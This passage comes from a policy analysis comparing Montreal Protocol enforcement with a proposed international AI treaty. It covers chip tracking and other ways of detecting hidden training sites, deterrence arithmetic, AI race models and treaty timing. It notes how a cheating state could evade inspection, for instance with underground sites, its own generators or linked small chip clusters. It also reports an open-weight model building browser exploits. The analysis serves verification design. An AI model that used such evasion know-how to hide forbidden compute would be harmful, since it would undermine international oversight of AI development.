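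| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips that were sold but never reached a declared site | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is computing |
| Power use | A large load that no declared site explains | Sites with their own generators, and computing spread over many small sites |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Underground sites, converted factories and whatever happens indoors |
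| Whistleblowers | The purpose of a project, perhaps before it starts | Projects with a few loyal or frightened staff |

Chip tracking comes closest to what Montzka's team did, comparing an expected total with a measured one. If manufacturers had sold ten million advanced chips and governments had declared nine million, a million would be unaccounted for, even if nobody knew who held them. But a site with 20,000 chips would hold only 0.2% of the total, and ordinary errors in counting broken, resold and scrapped chips could easily be larger. As with CFC-11, a small violation could fall within the margin of error, yet one hidden site could be enough to train a forbidden model.

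Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site in Tervia, and the chances are independent, at least one will succeed about 87% of the time. If Tervia puts the site underground and gives it its own generators, satellite images and power records become useless, and the chance of detection drops to 64%. The hidden CFC-11 production was exposed by very different kinds of evidence, from air samples in Hawaii to chemicals bought online, and the firms could not easily have suppressed all of it.

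Someone must also be free to publish the evidence or bring it to the committee. EIA needed no government's permission to buy samples or hand out its report. If only governments could submit evidence under an AI agreement, a whistleblower would first have to persuade one government to accuse another.

### Measuring what goes unseen

New monitoring stations would help show how reliable the Montreal Protocol's clean compliance records are. Before a station opens in a region not yet covered, researchers could record the emissions they expect based on the figures governments there have reported. If the first few years of measurements match, governments probably reported most of those figures honestly. If several stations detect large unexplained emissions, the committee has been missing a lot of cheating, or at least illegal production that governments did not know about.

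For AI, governments could run a blind trial before relying on any of these methods. A willing state would set up a legal cluster of several thousand chips, hide it as a cheat would, and let inspectors from other countries search for it among several decoys. Repeated trials would show how often each method succeeds and which methods tend to fail together. If inspectors usually found the cluster within weeks, a cooperative committee could start work reasonably confident that it knew about the serious cases. A state's clean record would mean little if inspectors usually failed, however helpful the committee was.

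## What cheating pays under an ozone treaty and under an AI treaty

The quality of inspection a treaty needs depends partly on how much a party could gain by cheating. Under the Montreal Protocol, most governments stood to gain very little, because giving up ozone-depleting chemicals was cheap and protected their own citizens. A government that broke a limit on advanced AI might expect a lasting lead over every rival. If that expectation is correct, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation before it succeeded. There are good reasons to doubt that the gain would be so large, but a government that believes it would be may still be tempted to cheat.

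### The price of protecting the ozone layer

States usually pursue their own interests, so a treaty has to make it in their interest to cooperate, as Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He thinks most environmental treaties fail to do this, and counts the Montreal Protocol among the few that succeed. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) uses Barrett's figures to show how favourable the incentives were. The table below gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

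| | All countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The agency expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody acted, and most of the benefits of acting came from avoiding such harm. Estimates over so long a period are uncertain, but acting alone would have been worth the cost even if the agency had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty.

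On these figures, the United States could have saved at most the $21 billion by cheating, and it would have lost some of the health benefits. Sunstein concludes that it had no incentive to defect. It still wanted a treaty, because its own cuts would achieve less and less as other countries' emissions grew. On the same forecasts, the world would lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

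Sunstein puts the global cost of the Montreal Protocol between 1987 and 2060 at $235 billion and the net benefit at roughly $900 billion. But Britain resisted controls at first, partly because it earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. Many developing countries did not expect enough benefit to justify the cuts, and joined with the promise of money from what became the Multilateral Fund.

### Companies that could sell the replacement

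A few large companies, including DuPont in the United States and Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain, made much of the world's supply of CFCs. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that these companies were also the best placed to develop and sell replacements. The treaty closed the CFC market to them but opened a market for the replacements. He describes these starting conditions as "unusually favourable".

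The replacements for CFCs were not readily available, however. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found that DuPont had stopped looking for most of them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when governments were already negotiating. That year an industry group predicted that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Many of the new chemicals eventually sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Companies could afford to develop them because the treaty guaranteed customers and several governments taxed the old chemicals. The American tax on CFC-11 began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995.

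This process tended to continue once it started. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), also by Barrett, describes how a panel that included industry experts identified alternatives and the parties then tightened the limits. Companies that expected further tightening had a reason to look for more alternatives.

The taxes also made smuggling profitable. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in smuggled value. Refitting a car's air conditioner for a new chemical cost between $200 and $800. A garage could therefore undercut its competitors by refilling the old system with illegal CFCs and still make up to $2,000 on each canister. DeSombre expected the trade to fade as old cars wore out, and noted that large industrial users avoided smuggled chemicals, which were often impure.

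The smugglers kept these profits, while their governments lost tax revenue and some of the health benefits. The same was largely true of China's foam makers and their government. Under an AI treaty, however, a government might want the forbidden product for itself.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The Montreal Protocol bans its parties from trading with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them. The drafters also planned a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, but experts judged it impracticable and the parties never adopted it. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough to persuade countries to join.

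The threat of a trade ban was credible because the parties would have gained by carrying it out. If only some countries cut production, factories can move to the others, which economists call leakage. A trade ban stops members from losing business this way. Most punishments lack this advantage because they also harm the states that impose them.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues that a penalty large enough to keep a state from leaving a treaty is also large enough to keep it from cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave exactly like a non-member. This assumes that the other parties can see what the state is doing. They usually can when a state withdraws, but a state that cheats secretly keeps its trading rights until somebody finds out.

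An AI treaty could ban the sale of advanced chips to non-parties. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's proposed treaty, estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories make the main component of all advanced AI chips. Members would have a reason to enforce the ban, because AI developers could otherwise move to countries without limits. But the ban would have little effect on a country that already held enough chips or could make its own.

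The chip companies would also have less to gain than DuPont did. A strict compute limit would reduce demand for their best products without giving them an obvious replacement to sell. Scher compares the CFC market, worth about $10 billion at the time of the protocol, with Nvidia's 2025 stock market value of $4 trillion. That ratio of 400 to one overstates the gap because it compares a year's sales with the value of a whole company. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC market was.

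### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to cheat. There is a probability *p* that inspectors catch it in time, before it has what it wanted, and it then pays a penalty *S*. Otherwise it keeps a gain *G*. It does at least as well by complying if

*pS* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

The numbers in the following table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | Gain *G* | Chance of being caught in time *p* | Smallest penalty *S* that deters |
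|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, as with ozone | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Very large gain | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Very large gain, better inspection | 1,000 | 0.9 | About 111 |
| Very large gain, near-perfect inspection | 1,000 | 0.99 | About 10 |

If the gain from cheating is a hundred times larger, the penalty needed to deter it is still about eleven times as heavy as in the first case, even when the chance of detection rises from 50% to 90%. Inspectors would have to catch 99% of violations to bring the required penalty back to its original level. A government that also cares about keeping its word would comply at a lower penalty in every case.

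Timing matters as much as the chance of detection. If inspectors always arrive after the cheat has made its gain, the penalty has to offset all of it. With a 90% chance of eventual detection, the smallest effective penalty in the third case would rise from 111 to about 1,111.

The other parties may be unable to impose any penalty at that stage. A government with a decisive military or economic advantage could ignore sanctions or threaten anyone who proposed them. Barrett observes that harsher punishments are generally less credible because they harm the punishers more, and that states can renegotiate a treaty when carrying out a threat no longer suits them. States facing a much stronger rival might well prefer to renegotiate. *S* would then be close to zero, regardless of the treaty's terms.

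This makes it more important to punish a government that cheats while its project is unfinished, for example by confiscating its chips. If inspectors only stop the project, the government has lost little and can try again. With no penalty, the condition holds only if *p* is 1, meaning that inspectors catch every violation.

Heavier penalties can also drive away honest members, because inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly penalise an honest party 5% of the time and detect cheating 50% of the time, deterring a party that could gain 1,000 by cheating requires a penalty of about 1,111. An honest party would then expect to lose about 56 to wrongful penalties, and would join only if membership was worth more than that loss plus the cost of complying. With a 90% chance of detection, the necessary penalty falls to about 118 and the expected loss to about 6. Better detection therefore discourages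 cheating without discouraging membership.

### Models of an AI race

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A higher safety level makes disaster less likely, and if disaster happens, every developer receives nothing.

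Suppose the leader's capability is 0.6 and its only rival's is 0.4. If the rival abandons all precautions, it scores 0.4, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level below 0.2. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, the leader wins with a system that is more than 80% likely to cause disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can increase with more competitors, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about one another's capabilities.

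In that model each developer chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop development for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit from continuing alone. For example, a firm would stop if another year of development would raise its future profits by 5% but carried an 8% risk of disaster.

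If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. The same happens if each has too little confidence that its rival is rational. Information is therefore useful when firms can act on it, which the earlier model did not allow. But at middling levels of trust, faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

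Fudenberg and Koh's later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or "pacing", which means slowing down so that safety can catch up. If it is high, only pacing lasts. Hiding new systems until their release makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

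*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the players race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a leader earns more than its rival but never wins outright, so a firm that stops still has something to protect. Much of the disagreement about whether danger restrains a race therefore depends on whether one player can win outright.

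*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) states the same premise more simply. It compares climate agreements with an agreement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The table below shows how one country ranks the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| This country | Its rival | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AGI |
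|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cheats | Cooperates | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheats | Cheats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Cheats | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the short term, a country does better by polluting, whether or not its rival does. As the damage mounts, a stable climate becomes worth more to the country than the savings from polluting, so it does best to cooperate if its rival cooperates. The essay argues that this change may never come with AGI, because using AI does not deplete it, a race may have only one round, and a rival's lead or safety failures are hard to see.

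However, the essay assumes this ranking of outcomes for AGI, and it acknowledges a strong objection. If racing makes a country likely to lose control of the AGI it builds, cheating while the other side cooperates may be close to that country's worst outcome.

### Does the winner take all?

The country leading in AI gains less if others soon catch up. Scher said in 2025 that plans to race ahead of China would give the United States only a couple of months to solve its safety problems. Rivals could also steal a leading model or build on one that somebody had released. A narrow lead makes being first less valuable, but it also makes it easier for a country in second place to take the lead by cheating.

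A more capable model also might not bring lasting dominance. A government would have to turn it into weapons, industrial output or political influence, and rivals would have time to respond unless it did so very quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Why AGI is not like climate change* replies that believing in the prize is enough to make governments race. That belief affects the deterrence condition because *G* is the gain the government expects.

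A country gains even less from cheating if the system it builds is unsafe. Scher argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its builder no advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, suggest that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The table below shows how these doubts could change a government's calculation, again with invented numbers. Lasting dominance is worth 1,000, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time.

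| What the government expects if it succeeds | Gain *G* | Smallest penalty *S* that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and lasting dominance | 1,000 | About 111 |
| A temporary lead worth 50 | 50 | About 6 |
| A one-in-five chance of dominance, otherwise the temporary lead | 240 | About 27 |
| Dominance, with a one-in-five chance of a disaster that costs it 2,000 | 400 | About 44 |

In the last case, the gain from cheating disappears if the chance of disaster rises to one in three, so no penalty would be needed. In the third case, however, even a fairly small chance of dominance accounts for most of the gain, so cheating remains attractive unless there are strong doubts that the race is winner-take-all.

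Fear of disaster also restrains a government only if holding back makes disaster less likely. If the government expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway, it faces much the same risk whether or not it holds back, and may prefer to be first. Inspections can help even if they catch few cheats, because showing each side that the other has stopped gives both a reason to believe that restraint will keep them safe.

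### Whether AI has substitutes

People bought CFCs to keep food cold or make insulating foam, and other chemicals could do those jobs. Many buyers of AI similarly want a particular service, such as translation or help in designing drugs. A system built for one task might provide it without the broad abilities that a treaty would restrict. Scher's version of the treaty would allow small experiments and let people keep using existing models, so much of today's commercial use could continue.

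DeSombre's history suggests that such substitutes need not be ready when governments sign. A treaty could create a market for them by requiring hospitals, banks and public agencies to buy only systems that pass agreed safety tests. Developers with the best testing methods might then favour strict rules, as DuPont came to favour international controls on CFCs. But a good substitute may not appear. Barrett warns that if expected innovations do not arrive, the cost of meeting an ambitious target can exceed the benefits, and the threat to enforce it stops being credible.

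Narrower systems also cannot provide everything that makes the most powerful ones attractive. Scher points out that more powerful AI is also more dangerous. A government that wants to be stronger than its rivals will not be satisfied with a safe product that its rivals can also buy. It might accept a limit that kept them from pulling ahead, but whether it does depends more on inspection than on substitutes.

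Sharing the benefits could reduce the gain from cheating more directly. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits. If a government expected to give up half of a gain of 1,000, the penalty needed at a 90% chance of detection would fall from 111 to about 56. Countries that stayed within the limit would also have less to fear from falling behind. But a winner too powerful to punish could break this promise too. Sharing benefits from the beginning would be safer, for instance by giving members access to approved models and computing power that they would lose if they left or cheated.

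### Estimating the prize

Researchers could test the winner-take-all premise by tracking how long leads last. For each major new ability, they could record when the first developer achieved it, when a second matched it, and how much the first earned in between. If rivals keep catching up within months, even as AI does more of the research, being first is probably of limited value. If the gaps grow with each generation of models, a lasting advantage is more plausible.

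Governments' beliefs need separate study. In exercises, teams of former officials from the leading AI powers could decide whether to break a compute limit, while the organisers vary how dangerous the forbidden system is and how good the inspections are. If fewer teams cheated as the danger rose, evidence about unsafe AI could deter some of the cheating that would otherwise require penalties. If they cheated mainly because they assumed the other side would, better inspections would probably help more than stronger warnings or heavier penalties.

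## Whether there is time for cooperation to work

Under the Montreal Protocol's rules, a complaint made in January would probably lead to a decision in November. That pace was tolerable for a treaty under which factories closed over several years. But a state could train a forbidden AI model long before November, and no later decision could guarantee that every copy was gone. Most of the delay comes from the meeting schedule rather than the cooperative method, so an AI treaty could act much faster if its members accepted more mistakes.

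### Ten months of procedure, three months of training

In this example, Tervia, the invented country, starts a training run above its treaty's compute limit on 1 January, and another party reports it the same day. Real detection would take longer. Firms secretly made CFC-11 for about five years before scientists exposed them. The table uses the time limits in the Ozone Secretariat's text of the Montreal procedure, with assumed meeting dates of mid-July for the committee and early November for the parties.

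| Day | Procedure | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another party complains to the secretariat | Begins |
| 2 | | Passes 10²⁴ operations, if it uses 20,000 H100 chips |
| 15 | Last day for the secretariat to forward the complaint | |
| 95 | | Ends, if it is as long as GPT-4's |
| 105 | Tervia's reply is due | |
| 182 | Last day for the file to reach the committee | |
| 196 | The committee recommends a response | |
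| 273 | | Ends, if it lasts nine months |
| 308 | The parties adopt a decision | |

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Grok 3 took 90 and Llama 3.1-405B took 89. Training runs have been getting longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Even a nine-month run would end five weeks before the parties met.

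A prompt reply from Tervia would save little time, because the committee normally meets only twice a year. The committee can meet more often, but only the parties can adopt its recommendations. The rules let the parties issue an "interim call" before a case is over, but only while formal dispute settlement is under way.

The November decision might also only begin an action plan that lasts several years. Repeat offenders go through the same process. UNEP's *Decision X/10*, adopted in 1998, directs the committee to respond to a "persistent pattern of non-compliance" with a report and recommendations to the parties, taking into account any progress the offender has made.

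Kyoto's enforcement branch was faster. It could decide a case about trading rights in about 14 weeks, and it suspended Greece's rights three and a half months after receiving the case, which is still about as long as it took to train GPT-4.

### How much changes in ten months

A developer without a large enough site could build one while the committee waited. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site, which would draw as much power as a large city, would take twelve. Finke also puts the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months, which is shorter than a ten-month procedure.

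AI development has also sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the models would improve about as much during ten months of procedure as they previously did in twenty months.

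The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would turn the ten months into 13 or 30. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

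Progress also appears to have accelerated at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 of the company's models predicted text from its own code. Since early 2026, the error measure has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not mean that the models are becoming useful seven times faster, but it makes it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic is limited to that company.

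These figures come from companies that compete openly. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and staff, and so move more slowly. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that about 80% of it came from AI helping with the research. This is the more troubling finding for a compute limit, because a state could benefit from that help while keeping its training runs within the limit.

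METR's work also shows how long outside scrutiny takes when a company cooperates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

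Finke would have governments put AI restrictions in force from the start and leave for later only the conditions for relaxing them, because AI development is fast and roughly exponential. The 1985 ozone convention could begin with research and leave binding cuts for later because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear.

### What later action can undo

Speed matters less when a late decision can still repair the damage. If a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 above its limit, the extra gas delays the recovery of the ozone layer, but the government can partly make up for it by destroying gas held in old refrigerators and foam. A forbidden AI model is harder to offset, because an employee or a thief can copy its files, and training fewer models next year would not remove the copies.

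Public release makes the problem worse, because a treaty body that later ruled the release unlawful could not recall the copies people had downloaded. GLM 5.3, for example, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Some environmental harm is permanent too. Extinct species do not return, and cutting CFCs later does not cure existing skin cancers. An unreleased model can also be easier to contain than a gas already in the air, because its owner can delete it or lock it in a guarded site. Inspectors could watch the owner do this, but they could not prove that no copy had left earlier, and the engineers would still know how they had trained the model. Some of the harm can be avoided even after a release. GLM 5.3 derived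 its attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so quicker updates would give attackers less time.

Speed and irreversibility therefore cause different problems. If developers trained models quickly but inspectors could always find and delete every copy, a late decision would expose the other parties only to the harm done in the meantime. Montreal's calendar would be quick enough if models took ten years to train, even if they were permanent. A compute limit faces both problems, because training runs are short and their results last. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive checks.

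### Stopping the run before deciding the case

The most direct fix is provisional suspension, in which a treaty body halts an activity while it investigates. The halt is a precaution rather than a finding of breach, so the body can keep asking friendly questions and offering help.

Irreversible harm justifies suspending a run on weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a run in Tervia is forbidden. Halting a lawful run does 10 units of harm, while letting a forbidden one finish does 100. The expected harm is 8 units from halting and 20 from waiting, so the panel should halt the run. If a later remedy could undo nine-tenths of the harm from a forbidden run, the expected harm from waiting would be only 2 units, and the panel should let the run continue while it asks questions. With these numbers, suspension is worthwhile above a 9% chance of breach if the harm is permanent, but only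 above 50% if nine-tenths of it can be repaired.

A low threshold means many pauses will fall on innocent developers. Suppose member states host 100 lawful large runs and one forbidden run a year. If inspectors wrongly suspect 5% of the lawful runs and have an 80% chance of catching the forbidden one, about six out of seven pauses will be mistakes.

Each mistaken pause could be fairly cheap. Developers save their progress during training, so a paused run can resume where it stopped. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 prices, 20,000 H100 chips cost about $625 million. If they last five years, leaving them idle for a fortnight wastes about $5 million. Losing time to competitors is the greater harm, and a government might make accusations just to slow another country's companies. A treaty could discourage this by compensating developers for mistaken pauses and making accusers pay for reckless complaints.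 A pause could also expire unless a new vote renewed it, as on the escalation ladder described earlier.

### Faster panels, replies and exits

A committee that meets in July cannot halt a training run in January, so someone has to be on call, perhaps a standing panel of three experts that could decide within two days. However, small panels make more mistakes. If each expert misjudges one case in five, independently of the others, a majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%. The panel could therefore order a short pause and leave any finding of breach to the full committee.

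Short deadlines for replies can also produce wrongful findings. An understaffed ministry could easily miss the five-day deadline in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the other parties might take its silence as a sign of guilt. The treaty could require records and access to the site within days, since the operator should be able to provide both quickly, but allow a month or more to explain why the breach happened. A failure to reply would then lead to an inspection rather than a finding of non-compliance.

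Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction time for a site to house AI chips. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to match the leading members and started building such a site, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

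The notice period is also shorter than Montreal's procedure. If Tervia gave notice on the day of the complaint, its membership could end about two months before the committee had to receive the file. The twelve months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues would keep Tervia in the agreement until after the November decision, but it would also delay the withdrawal of honest members that faced a real threat from outside. A long notice period does allow time for diplomacy. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed the decision before the notice expired, although it announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

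A short notice period would also push the committee to reach a verdict before the accused state left, with less evidence and more risk of error. The treaty could avoid this by letting open investigations, and any pause, continue after a withdrawal takes effect.

### Fewer chips, more time

Governments can also slow the forbidden activity rather than speed up the committee. At the chip speed assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second), how long a developer needs to reach 10²⁴ operations depends on how many chips it can use together.

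| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | About nine and a half months |
| 16 | About five years |

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows clusters of up to 16 chips outside monitored sites. A cheat using one such cluster would need about five years to complete a banned training run, which is long enough for even a committee on the Montreal Protocol's schedule to respond. However, a cheat who secretly linked many clusters could finish far sooner.

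The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under seven months. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips. They considered removing existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they rejected the idea because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

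### Which duties can wait

A slow procedure is usually acceptable for reporting duties. If a small state files its annual incident statistics in November instead of January, the delay does little harm. Inventories of large computing sites are more urgent because they soon go out of date. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at the same rate, a year-old inventory would omit about 60% of it.

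Breaches of conduct duties vary more in how long they can wait. An overdue audit of a well-protected site can wait a few months. A developer about to release an untested model, or one that has left a powerful model poorly guarded, cannot be given that long, because release and theft are hard to reverse. The treaty could require the developer to withhold the model or move it to a safer site while the committee helps the government improve its supervision.

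A training run that breaches a hard limit requires a quick response while it is in progress. Once the run has stopped and inspectors have secured any model, the committee can begin facilitation and take its time. If Tervia's regulator failed to notice the run because it had no engineers, the parties could spend a year helping it hire and train some.

### Timing a response

Governments could test whether a treaty body would act in time. A willing developer could start harmless training runs at its monitored sites, and the test's organisers would secretly label some of the runs as forbidden. Inspectors would investigate using the logs and other evidence, and a panel would decide which runs to halt. The organisers would record how long each decision took and how many lawful runs the panel halted by mistake.

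If panels halted most forbidden runs within a week and few lawful ones, there would be time for cooperation after a pause. If they needed months, or could act quickly only by also stopping many of the lawful ones, the treaty would have to rely more on limiting chips.

METR could also repeat its assessment every six months and extend it to other developers. If progress kept accelerating, deadlines that worked when governments signed the treaty would soon be too long. The treaty could instead set its deadlines as a fraction of the shortest time anyone would need to complete a forbidden run, and have inspectors recalculate that time every quarter.

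## How far states answer for private AI developers

A compliance committee can question a government, help it or suspend its rights, but companies build most frontier AI. Governments are not automatically responsible for what their companies do. If a private developer in Tervia, the invented country from earlier sections, carried out a forbidden training run, whether Tervia had breached the treaty would depend largely on the treaty's wording. Even if the treaty is carefully worded, a government can report only what it knows, and the company usually knows about a training run before the government does.

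### When private conduct counts as the state's own

Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state answers for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. These organs include provincial and local governments, and the state answers for them even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a provincial government in Tervia used its powers to help a laboratory hide a cluster of chips, Tervia would be responsible even if the national government had forbidden it. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is using public powers given to it by law, for instance when a private testing firm issues licences on a ministry's behalf.

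Other private conduct usually counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. Judges have required a high degree of control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for everything they did. By that standard, a government that pays for a developer's chips and buys its models would not automatically be responsible for the developer's illegal training run, though it would be if its officials had ordered the run.

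A state can become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation became an act of the state. A government that discovered a forbidden model and kept it for its army might be adopting the training run, although it could reply that it had only confiscated the result. Drafters could remove the doubt with a rule that any state that keeps or uses a forbidden model is treated as having trained it.

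### Due diligence

Even when a company's conduct is not the state's own, the state may have failed to supervise the company properly. The usual standard is due diligence, which requires the state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private actors under its control. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), a non-binding advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, explains what this involves.

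The court held that states must regulate private companies as well as public bodies, and must back the rules with monitoring and enforcement. If a state fails to limit its companies' emissions, the wrongful act is the state's own omission, so nobody has to show that the companies acted on its behalf. A state is responsible if it did not take the measures within its power, not merely because harm occurred.

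The court expects a state to do more when harm is likely or serious, and when the state has greater resources. A state that lacks the means to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault, but limited means do not excuse undue delay. Scientific uncertainty is no excuse either if there are plausible signs of a risk. Applied to AI, this standard would require far more of a country with several leading developers than of Tervia.

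The court can also find a state responsible for a breach that has caused no damage. It requires damage only for compensation, and the link between the breach and the damage must then be "sufficiently direct and certain". A government that never inspected its AI laboratories could therefore be in breach even if no model had escaped or been stolen.

The opinion is about the environment, and it is unclear how far general international law requires the same care over AI. The court also cites an older and broader duty from a case about mines in Albanian waters. Under that duty, a state must not "knowingly" let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Proving the state's knowledge would be difficult if only the company knew. It would be better for an AI treaty to spell out the supervision it requires of states.

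### Promising a result

A treaty can avoid arguments about diligence by making the state answerable for a result. The International Court of Justice says that, under the Paris Agreement, submitting a climate plan is an obligation of result, while carrying it out is an obligation of conduct, which requires best efforts. The court adds that the two types overlap and neither is always more demanding. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedules work as obligations of result because they limit each country's total, regardless of who produced it.

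Suppose a treaty allows a country, Tervia, to produce 1,000 tonnes of a refrigerant. Its ministry licenses three companies to make 950 tonnes between them, and they make exactly that much, but a fourth company secretly makes 80. Tervia is then 30 tonnes over its limit, however careful its inspectors were. If the treaty had required only reasonable steps to prevent overproduction, Tervia might have complied.

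Yang describes how China turns its national limits into rules for companies. The environment ministry sets the total production capacity and divides quotas among the companies that apply. Companies need a quota licence to make, import or export the chemicals, and must register what they sell, use, recycle and destroy. Local officials carry out inspections and unannounced checks. The ministry typically bans new production capacity a couple of years before the treaty freezes production.

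The foam makers who secretly went back to CFC-11 evaded this system. Most foam companies were small or medium-sized, and the hidden factories supplying them had no licences for officials to check. Under the treaty's ban, China was answerable for that production whether or not its government knew. Under a duty of due diligence, any dispute would have been about how well China had supervised the industry, and its admission of weak monitoring would have counted against it. In practice the stricter rule made little difference, because no party appears to have brought a case.

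A treaty duty to "ensure" compliance may not be an obligation of result. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read the duty of states to "ensure" that seabed mining companies they sponsor follow the rules as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee. If drafters want a compute limit to be an obligation of result, it would be clearer to prohibit any run above a stated size on a party's territory, whoever carries it out.

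An obligation of result may seem harsh on a government that did everything it could. The committee could soften it by finding a breach whenever the result was not achieved, but basing its response on how diligent the government had been. A government deceived by a company it had supervised well would get help, while one that had never inspected the company could face penalties.

### Whether a committee keeps a state out of court

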